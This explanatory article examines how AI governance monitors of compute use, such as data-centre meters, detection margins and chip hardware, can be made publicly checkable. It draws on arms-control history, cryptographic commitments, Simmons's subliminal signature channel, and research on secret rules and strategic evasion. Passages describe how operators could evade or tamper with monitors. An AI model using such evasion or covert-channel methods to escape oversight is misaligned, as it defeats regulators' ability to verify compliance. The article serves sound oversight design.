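# Public checking of AI monitoring systems: openness, independent audit and resistance to evasion

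## What does it mean to check a monitoring system?

In AI governance, a monitoring system is the combination of sensors, software, detection rules, logs and people that checks whether an AI developer, a model or a chip follows a rule. The rule may come from a national law, an export licence, a treaty or a company's own promise. Most of the systems under discussion are still proposals. As with any inspector, outsiders need a way to tell whether the monitor works and whether the people running it are honest. One answer is to publish the monitor's code, detection rules and records so that outsiders can examine them, but a company planning to break the rule can read them too.

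Researchers call the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover must show that it complies, and the verifier, which may be a regulator, another state or an auditor, checks the prover's claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence in which the prover declares what it did, the verifier checks the declaration, and enforcement may follow.

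### One example, from meter to penalty

Suppose a data centre must report its training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) to a regulator, and the law requires approval for any run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Monitoring starts with data collection. For each run, the operator declares who ordered it, how long it lasted and how much computation it used. Independent measurements supplement the declaration and could come from power meters, devices that copy the traffic between chips, or features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues add human sources, such as whistleblowers and staff interviews.

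The software then applies a detection rule to decide what to flag. In this data centre, it estimates total computation from the meters, subtracts the declared runs, and raises a flag if more than 5 per cent remains unexplained. The legal limit of 10²⁶ has to be public because operators can't comply with a limit they don't know, but the regulator could keep the 5 per cent margin secret, since it is only a choice about how to look for violations. The regulator can also test the declared runs directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an outside party can re-run small segments of a run and compare the results with what the operator declared, which takes much less computing power than repeating the whole run.

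The log records every reading, flag and software change in chronological order. The system uses the log to produce a report for the regulator, which might be as short as the word "compliant". The response is whatever people do about a flag, from a telephone call to a fine. The body that monitors need not be the body that enforces. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations but refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

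An operator can break the rule by lying in a declaration, by honestly declaring a forbidden run and hoping that nobody notices, or by leaving a run out. It needs only one of these to work, so Baker and colleagues estimate that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, which a rational violator will target.

Monitors fail in two ways that need different repairs. Evasion means breaking the rule in a way the monitor does not flag, even though it works as designed. For example, an operator might keep an undeclared run inside the 5 per cent margin. The regulator needs a better detection rule or better sensors to catch this. Tampering means altering the monitor, its inputs or its records, such as by changing the meter readings. Seals, guards and records that nobody can rewrite without being detected help the regulator counter it.

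### What to publish, and to whom

Four kinds of material could leave the building.

| Material | In the data centre | What a reader could check | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that turns meter readings into flags | Whether the method is sound | Programming faults that an intruder could use |
| Detection rules and thresholds | The 5 per cent margin; the number of segments to re-run | Whether the rule is strict enough and the same for every operator | How much a violator can hide |
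| Logs | Readings, flags, software changes | Whether the monitor ran without gaps | When a company trains, and on what scale |
| Audit findings | An auditor's account of how well declarations matched the meters | Whether an independent party found problems | Weak points that the operator has not yet repaired |

The code, the logs and the margin could each be open to everyone, to accredited auditors under a duty of confidence, or to the regulator alone, and each can be decided separately. For example, the data centre could publish its code online, open its logs to auditors and share the margin only with the regulator.

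These choices affect three security aims: protecting secrets, keeping records intact and catching violators. Publishing something can help one aim and hurt another. If the operator publishes every log entry as it happens, it becomes hard to rewrite the log secretly, but competitors learn the operator's training schedule. If the regulator publishes the 5 per cent figure, no trade secret leaks and the records are as safe as before, but operators learn how much they can hide.

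### Transparency, auditability and public verifiability

People often use "transparency", "auditability" and "public verifiability" interchangeably. A system is transparent if information about its design, data and decisions is available. It is auditable if an authorised independent party can check it, using access the public may lack. It is publicly verifiable if anyone can check, without special permission, that it works as claimed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) stresses that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent, though transparency helps the auditor.

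The data centre can have any of the three without the others. Suppose it posts the monitor's code and thresholds online and lets nobody in. That is transparency, but a reader cannot tell whether the machines inside run the posted code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, make the same point about automated government decisions: however open the rule, people can still wonder whether officials used it in their case. (Remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running, is one attempt to close this gap.)

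The operator might publish nothing and still let an accredited firm read the code and compare the logs with the meters. The system is then auditable, but the public has to trust the firm's findings.

Some designs allow public verification with very little transparency. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer and an auditor load a model, the test code and the test data into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's owner and can attest to the code it runs. The tests run there, and the signed results go to a public registry. Users can check that they are dealing with a model that passed, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the test questions stay private. A data centre could publish a monthly compliance result in the same way. However, outsiders can check only that a particular program ran on particular inputs and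 gave a particular answer. The result doesn't show whether the program was a good test or whether the meters gave it accurate readings.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers' standard reply to anyone who wants to keep a system's workings secret goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. It also draws the wider lesson that any secret is a place where a system may break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

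One practical reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret cipher is that an army can change a stolen key far faster than it can design and distribute a new cipher. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, gave another reason in a 2008 comment on the blog of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. One can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess a random key, but not the odds that they will guess an algorithm. For a key of 128 random bits, a single guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸.

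A detection rule usually has no such key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, gives two conditions that a legitimate secret generally meets: the defender can replace it easily, and an adversary who queries the system cannot extract it. The 5 per cent margin meets neither condition well. The regulator cannot change it much, because it has to reflect how accurate the meters are. Over the years, an operator will also get a fair idea of the margin by seeing which discrepancies lead to an inquiry.

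Unlike ciphers, detection rules also depend on how the other side behaves. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax agency that looks for features of returns that were associated with fraud in the past. If the agency publishes the list, cheats change their returns and the features stop predicting fraud. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sees the same risk in tests of AI systems, where a prover who knows a test in detail can "teach to the test" and pass it while defeating its purpose.

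A monitoring system can sometimes be given a secret key. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) built a detector of attacks on computer networks in which each installation had its own key, so an attacker who knew the algorithm still would not know how a particular copy would judge a message. They reported strong detection across various keys and a proof of concept against an attack disguised as normal traffic.

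Random inspection achieves something similar more simply. Suppose the regulator announces that it will re-run 60 randomly chosen segments of every declared run, and keeps secret only which ones it will pick. If the operator has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, and re-running a false segment always exposes it, then *n* independent draws miss the fraud with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5 per cent of segments false and 60 draws, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Knowing all this helps the operator little, and Felten could calculate the risk. But the method covers only declared runs, so for undeclared ones the regulator must still rely on the meters and their margin.

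So the principle partly carries over to monitoring. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies it to AI, objects mainly to secrecy as the chief protection and accepts it as one measure among several. On that reading, the regulator may withhold its 5 per cent figure, but it should design the monitor to lose only some of its power to detect if the figure leaks.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

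Random inspection works only if the operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which segments the regulator drew. Kroll and colleagues point out that ordinary logs are files like any others, so someone with access can rewrite them to show events that never happened. Three cryptographic tools help address this problem.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint. Finding another file with the same fingerprint would take an infeasible amount of computation. Anyone who noted the hash of a log in March can therefore tell in June whether the log has changed.

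A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed this exact file. The signer computes the signature with the private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature does not show that the file's contents are true, because an operator can also sign false meter readings.

A commitment fixes a secret now so that its owner can reveal it later and others can check that it hasn't changed. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. One common construction combines the secret *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). To open the commitment, the owner reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The random number prevents others from finding the secret by trying every possible value. If the regulator published a hash of its margin alone, and the margin were a whole number from 1 to 20, an operator could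 hash all twenty and see which one matched.

Both sides of the example can use commitments. The operator commits to its saved snapshots during training, before the regulator draws its sample. The regulator commits to its margin in January and opens the commitment in December, so that operators can check that it did not change the margin during the year to catch one of them. They would need further evidence that it applied that margin. A party can still refuse to open its commitment, and a dishonest one can publish a meaningless value or destroy the secret, so the law has to treat a refusal to open as a violation. For logs that grow every day, engineers have extended the same tools into transparency logs, which are public records in which outsiders can detect a removed or altered entry.

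### How the idea reached AI

By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed that problem. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had dozens of authors from universities, companies and research institutes. It compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity. Its central idea was the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument.

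Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms of three kinds: institutional, software and hardware. The institutional mechanisms were outside audits, red teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws), bounties for finding bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms were audit trails, tools for interpreting models, and machine learning that protects private data. The hardware mechanisms were secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics. They favoured dealing with secrecy by giving auditors privileged access to private information, which is auditability in the sense used here. They judged audit trails "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI, and pointed to aircraft flight recorders as a precedent.

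Five years later, the question had moved from companies to states. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defined verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions without compromising the AI system's security or proprietary information. The brief lists four routes (human-led audits, software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers) and focuses on computing power, which is physical, measurable and concentrated in few hands. In one of its models, which is similar to the data centre above, developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power verify the notification before granting access. The Board considered this technically feasible. It found that experts disagreed about monitoring built into chips for use between states, with estimates ranging from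 two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also described a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which basic facts such as a data centre's location may expose strategic secrets.

Some of the technology for these checks now exists. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks the underlying technology is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined great power. Equipment for monitoring an entire data centre is less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device, still only a schematic, that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that a verifier could later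 check for undeclared work.

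## Why do those being monitored resist being seen?

A government that has broken no rules might still refuse to install a traffic-copying gateway on a cluster of AI chips, because its intelligence agency could also use the same cluster. Political scientists and weapons engineers have studied this kind of refusal for decades, mostly in nuclear arms control.

### A model of the trade-off

Weapons cost the world about 2.2 per cent of its output in 2016, and rival states could save money by agreeing to limit them, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. They ask why states so often refuse to.

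Their model has two states, a prover that could arm and a verifier that wants to prevent it. In each period the verifier either takes some costly action, which could range from building more weapons to invading, or offers to settle their disputes. The prover chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs *k* and produces weapons with probability λ. If it produces none, the verifier detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the prover is open. But inspectors may also see things that would help the verifier in a war or an arms race.

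If the prover stays closed, a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

Here *S* is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, *G* is how much better off the prover would be with new weapons than under punishment for cheating, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, since the verifier discovers cheating either when the weapons appear or when the monitor catches the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 1 and *G* = 6, the verifier needs at least a 43 per cent chance of detection in each period. If *G* rises to 8, it needs at least 65 per cent.

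Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The prover has to admit inspectors only if satellites and spies can't meet it. A security requirement then applies too. Inspection must not reveal so much that the verifier would gain more by attacking or outbuilding the prover than by keeping the deal. Suppose an agreement needs a 43 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and satellites provide 20 per cent. Inspectors could raise that to 35 per cent, but by then they would have seen a decisive weakness in the prover's air defences. No level of inspection satisfies both requirements, so the two states go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

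The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection were imperfect. On this account, the obstacle is that the verifier cannot credibly promise to ignore what else it learns. A monitor that reveals less would therefore make new agreements possible.

The model assumes that inspection costs nothing and that the monitor never accuses an innocent prover, and these simplifications matter for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect their results to hold with a modest rate of false alarms, but they accept that a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain, because a prover that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

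### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing international inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because they would also have exposed how Saddam Hussein was protected. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites linked to his security or residences. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

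Koblentz found no evidence for the conventional explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That claim is harder to establish because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington.

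Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but never their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and France wanted inspections before it would agree to limits, but Britain refused. The Admiralty admitted internally that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain worried about its friends as well as its enemies, because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

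The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most useful case for designers, because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed to reach an agreement and then succeeded. In the talks of 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew that this system could miss some violations, but judged it good enough.

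The Soviet side had its own reasons for changing course. In 1985 Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, summed up the old Soviet view as that verification without disarmament amounted to espionage. According to Coe and Vaynman, by the second round of INF talks Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mainly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. So a prover that cites security may be hiding a violation, a real military secret or an embarrassment, and the verifier often cannot tell which.

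The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Nobody has measured how much of that arming the trade-off caused, but the archives show convincingly that officials worried about the trade-off. Other things also affect whether states reach agreement. Uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

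### Applying the trade-off to AI

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adopts Coe and Vaynman's argument. It says the trade-off gets better or worse depending on how sensitive the information is, how specific the monitor's output is, and what the verifier can already find out by itself.

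Sensitivity depends on who uses the data centre. A cloud company may dislike disclosing its customers' workloads, while an intelligence agency may find the same disclosure intolerable. Specificity is how much a check reveals beyond what it was meant to establish. A meter that reports "below the limit" once a month reveals much less than a device that stores network traffic. If a check could show compliance and nothing else, there might be no trade-off. What the verifier already knows also matters. An inspection that reveals the size of a building does the prover no harm if foreign satellites have already photographed it.

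Harack and colleagues give the example of chip locations. A verifier would like to visit each declared site and check that the right chips are there. But armed forces that regard those chips as part of their strength won't want a rival to have a list of addresses, which could help it plan an attack, including a cyberattack. Businesses may mind much less. The report therefore considers hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without revealing where they are.

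Satellites can't monitor AI as well as they monitored missile silos, because they show roughly how large a data centre is but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Spies may find out more, but a government that publishes their findings may expose them. Harack and colleagues conclude that verifying compliance with rules on AI development will need the cooperation of the party being checked, which is where the trade-off applies.

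They are optimistic about human inspectors. An inspector in a data centre sees racks, cables and the layout of the building, and is very unlikely to learn a serious secret unless the state has put its AI chips next to something like a weapons laboratory. But there are too many chips to inspect easily. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million for data centres in 2023. Inspectors also can't see what a chip is computing. Checking that requires digital access, which could also expose secrets.

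### Proving a negative

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it is much harder to prove that it lacks the capability or that no hidden team is working on it. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. It makes the trade-off worse because often the only way a state can show that something did not happen is to show what happened instead.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips and promises not to train any model above a certain size. If it accounts fully for the work of 90,000 chips, the other 10,000 could still have trained a forbidden model. To account for more of them, it has to open the records of more lawful users. It will probably leave its most sensitive work until last, so accounting for the final few thousand chips may reveal more secrets than accounting for all the others together.

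This accounting works because computing power is finite, but it doesn't cover chips that the country never declared, so Harack and colleagues would search for those separately. Secret chip production would make the calculation inaccurate, although the country would still have to find the money and engineers for it.

### The sensor that both sides had to trust

Even a state that agrees to host a sensor will want to know what it is sending. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The host country would allow the other country's monitoring equipment, such as seismometers, on its territory. The monitoring country feared that the host would alter the readings on their way out, while the host feared that the equipment would transmit more than agreed.

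*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why encrypting a sensor's readings protects the monitoring country but not the host. Suppose the sensor adds 16 zeros to each 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits with a key that it shares with the monitoring country. If the host tampers with the message, the decrypted result will end in 16 zeros only about once in 65,000 attempts, so the monitoring country can trust what it receives. But the host sees only scrambled data leaving its territory and cannot tell what it contains.

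If the monitoring country gave the host a single shared key to decrypt messages, the host could also use it to forge them, for example by sending a false reading that showed no activity on the day of a test. As a compromise, the monitoring country could release each key after the message has arrived. That prevents forgery, but if the message contained stolen secrets, the host would find out only after they had been sent.

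A digital signature solves this by using separate private and public keys. The sensor encrypts its readings with the private key, and the host receives the public key in advance so that it can decrypt them. The host can then check that each message contains only the expected data before forwarding it, but still cannot forge a message that would be accepted. The readings are no longer secret, but neither side needed secrecy for seismometer data.

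If the monitoring country holds the signing key, it could invent evidence of a test. In 1988 Simmons described a remedy in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party contributes its own authentication channel, and the system links them so that no one can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. An outside arbiter can then trust the data too. Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly and considered only manipulation of its data.

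Simmons had also found that the signatures could carry hidden information. In many schemes a message has more than one valid signature, and the sender can choose among them. If there are two, the sender's choice can convey one hidden bit to anyone who knows the code. The host still decrypts the message, finds exactly the expected reading and lets it through. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that some signature schemes could hide as much information as they openly carried. Even a few bits may matter, since ten are enough to identify one silo if a state hides its missiles among 1,000.

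The practical danger is less certain. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency accepted the method in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and one of the blog's readers doubted Simmons's account of how the problem arose in arms talks. Designers can remove this channel with signatures that leave the sender no choice in how to sign, though the timing of messages can still carry information.

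Signed monitoring data did become normal. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, from Sandia, recommended public-key methods for the treaty's international network, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* notes that a station needs data authentication to be certified. Warhead monitoring is harder because the host may need to remove sensitive information before releasing the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box that signs the data and passes it to the host, which can black out sensitive parts before forwarding the rest. The design is meant to keep the monitoring party confident that the remaining data is authentic.

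### Information barriers

The host cannot let the inspector see measurements of a real warhead, because they might reveal its design. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier compares the raw measurements with a criterion both sides have agreed on and displays only a pass or a fail.

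The host and the inspector must then both trust the inspection equipment. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* requires both to approve it as unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to its agreed tasks. The host has to certify that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector has to authenticate it, confirming that a "pass" is genuine.

These two jobs conflict. The simplest way to authenticate the device would be to compare its verdicts with the raw measurements, but those are secret. An inspector might also want to take the device home and dismantle it after use, when its memory could contain warhead data. The host would like to examine the device in private beforehand and keep it afterwards. The longer the host has the device, the more reason the inspector has to suspect tampering.

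In 2007, Britain and Norway began building a device together to try to avoid this problem. As a country without nuclear weapons, Norway could not learn anything about warhead design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered unit, made from standard commercial components, that connects to a gamma-ray detector. The unit tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. The team wrote the software once in a high-level programming language and once in instructions much closer to the machine's own, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate.

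In 2012 the partners tested it on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners still called it a research tool and were working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object. A pass also would not show whether the object was a warhead or just some plutonium in a similar container.

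A 2010 exercise showed how much inspectors' confidence depends on what they know about the surroundings. Norwegians played the inspectors at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts successfully protected their secrets by withholding the building plans and refusing to discuss how the containers were made. But without this information, the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals and the detector would work, or whether the hosts could fake a measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy, having verified very little.

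### Where AI differs from warheads

Much of this carries over to a data centre. A monitor can report a pass or a fail instead of the workload, the operator can read each report before it leaves, and both sides can take part in the design. Cryptography has also advanced a great deal since Simmons's time. Harack and colleagues cite Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, as an example of earlier work that judged AI verification politically infeasible, and object that such work did not consider methods that check a computation while keeping its contents private. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, are one such method.)

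This answers the problem of specificity well, but each side would still have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with the verification equipment, as Britain and Norway did with a much simpler device. The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose needs new verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think it could be ready within a few years if states made a serious effort.

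The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for the models themselves. Inspectors can seal a warhead, follow it and confirm that it has been dismantled. A model is a file, and deleting one copy in front of an inspector doesn't prove that every copy is gone. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data, which is one reason they prefer to base verification on chips. Leaks are also more serious for models, because stolen weights will run on any suitable chips, while someone who steals warhead drawings still needs plutonium and a factory.

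AI also changes faster than nuclear material. The isotopes in a piece of plutonium hardly change over a decade, so Britain and Norway could spend eight years on one measurement and still find it useful. A developer may update a model every week, and the chips and training methods change too. If the host and inspector need months to approve a test that depends on a model's details, the developer will have replaced the model before they finish.

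## Does publishing the detection rules help people evade them?

If the regulator in the data-centre example published its 5 per cent margin, an operator would know exactly how much computation it could hide. If the margin were secret, the operator would have to guess, and hiding 5 per cent when the true margin was 3 would trigger an inspection. So it might hide less, or decide that hiding anything isn't worth the risk.

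Bank regulators have argued for years about whether publishing their models helps banks evade them. The US Federal Reserve regularly estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the results to help set how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. For a long time the Fed gave banks only a broad description of the models behind these stress tests. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in a 2016 speech that full disclosure would let banks "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model" and take risks where the test measured them badly. In a draft of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the economists Leitner and Williams (2020) quote the speech and examine its reasoning with a mathematical model.

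### What secrecy costs an honest bank

In the model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. Only the bank knows ω, the value of the risky asset in a crisis. The bank gains *u*(ω) from holding the risky asset, which is never negative, while society gains *v*(ω), which is positive only if ω is high enough. The regulator has a noisy estimate of ω and passes the bank if the estimate reaches a pass mark that both sides know. A bank that fails the test must give up the asset and pay a cost *c*. Publishing the regulator's model means telling the bank the estimate before it invests.

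A bank that knows the estimate buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even if it also knows that the asset is dangerous. A bank that doesn't know has to work out its chance of passing, *p*(ω), and buys only if

*p*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ (1 − *p*(ω))*c*

A simplified version of the functions in the 2020 draft shows the effect. Let ω be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, with *u* = 1 and *v* = ω − 0.5. Society then wants only assets worth more than 0.5. The regulator's estimate also runs from 0 to 1, and if the pass mark is 0.5, the bank passes with probability 0.25 + 0.5ω. A regulator who could see ω directly would gain 0.125 on average.

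| What the regulator does | Cost of failing | Risky assets the bank buys | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the estimate; pass mark 0.5 | Any | All that will pass | 0.042 |
| Keeps it secret; pass mark 0.5 | 1 | Those worth more than 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Keeps it secret; pass mark 0.5 | 3 | None | 0 |
| Keeps it secret; pass mark 0.25 | 3 | Those worth more than 0.5 | 0.109 |
| Reveals only whether the estimate is above 0.55; pass mark 0.5 | 0.1 | If above, all; if not, those worth more than 0.5 | 0.048 |

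When failing costs the bank 1, it wants at least an even chance of passing, and secrecy doubles the gain to society. When failing costs 3, it wants a 75 per cent chance, which no asset below the maximum value offers. The bank therefore avoids good assets as well as bad ones, and society would do better if the regulator published the test. But if the regulator keeps the test secret and makes it easier, the bank invests in good assets again and still avoids bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove that, in general, complete secrecy is better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

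Some disclosure can still be better than none. If failing costs a bank only 0.1, secrecy deters almost nobody, and the highest average gain the regulator can achieve with it in this example is 0.042. The average gain rises to 0.048 if the regulator announces only whether its estimate is above or below 0.55. A bank that hears "below" knows it will probably fail and gives up its worst assets, while a bank that hears "above" buys any asset. Leitner and Williams (2023) find that partial disclosure may be best when, for example, banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls do little harm. The regulator must be able to commit to the announcement rule, since it would later be tempted to tell every bank "below".

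The theorem also requires a pass mark that suits the bank. Suppose half of all banks care little about failing the test and the other half care a great deal. If the regulator sets a single pass mark and keeps it secret, the first half buys everything and the second half buys nothing, so society gains at most 0.021, half of what publication would bring. AI regulators could easily face this problem. A large cloud company can survive an investigation that would ruin a start-up, and a secret margin might lead the start-up to leave lawful computing capacity idle. Leitner and Williams cite evidence from Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016) that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less.

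### The price of opacity

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name strategic classification. For example, a lender sorts applicants into good and bad risks, and applicants can spend effort or money to look like better risks, such as by opening extra credit cards. In the standard version, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the lender predicts how applicants will respond to its published rule and sets the bar higher to allow for it.

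Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the lender uses such a rule but hides it. Applicants then try to infer the rule *f* from what happened to other people, and respond to their guess, *f̂*. The price of opacity is the lender's error rate under the hidden rule minus its error rate under the published one:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

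If the price is positive, the lender makes fewer mistakes by publishing.

A small error in the guess can lead to many wrong decisions. Suppose applicants with a true score above 0 deserve a loan, and anyone can raise their apparent score, but raising it by more than 2 points isn't worth the effort. The lender sets the threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, all the deserving applicants meet it and nobody else finds it worth trying, so the lender makes no mistakes. If it hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 1.9, everyone with a true score between 0 and 2 falls just short and is wrongly refused. If scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 48 per cent of all applicants.

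Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition. Let E be the set of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule or only guess it. The price of opacity is positive whenever

P(E) > 2err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁

where err(*f*\*, *f*\*) is the error rate of the best possible published rule and ε₁ is the extra error of the lender's actual rule. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error rate that the lender's rule would have if published. If that rate is 5 per cent, hiding the rule does harm once E includes more than 10 per cent of applicants. The reason is that everyone in E would pass under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. Hiding the rule corrects the lender's mistake for those who didn't deserve to pass, but they can't outnumber the mistakes that the published rule makes. Everyone else in E is a new mistake. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and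 there are cases in which the price is negative.

The experiments used Hardt's method for setting the bar. On artificial data like the example above, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few other people's results. It fell to about 30 points and levelled off once applicants saw around 100 results, although by then they could estimate the rule almost perfectly. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with six features that applicants could change. Here it was about 9 points for applicants with little information and about 4 points for those who had seen 4,096 results. About half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under the published rule failed when they had little information. One simulated applicant would have received a loan by reporting honestly, but she was refused after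 changing her details because most of her contacts had been refused.

These results support publication less strongly for a monitoring system than for a lender. In this model, secrecy only changes results from acceptance to refusal, so it never lets through an extra person who should have failed. The price of opacity also treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad, but a regulator looking for a forbidden training run might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. The work does show that secrecy harms compliant operators, and that it most harms those with few contacts, such as a small laboratory that can't hire a former inspector to explain what usually triggers an inquiry.

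### When the rule changes over time

A regulator also revises its rules as it learns. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges a long sequence of people and updates the rule along the way. If the current rule is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each step into the past multiplies a rule's weight by γ, so a γ close to 1 means people have a long memory.

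Shao and colleagues compare the largest number of mistakes a decision-maker could be forced to make when the rule is published and when it is hidden. With a published rule, the bound on this number grows with *k*<sub>out</sub>, the number of disguises available to one person, and with the complexity of the set of possible rules. With a hidden rule, their algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of up to about *k*<sub>in</sub>/(1 − γ), where *k*<sub>in</sub> is the number of people who could disguise themselves as the same person. The memory part of this factor, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 when γ = 0.9. Shao and colleagues also show that any deterministic method must incur the memory factor in some settings and the disguise factor, *k*<sub>in</sub>, in others.

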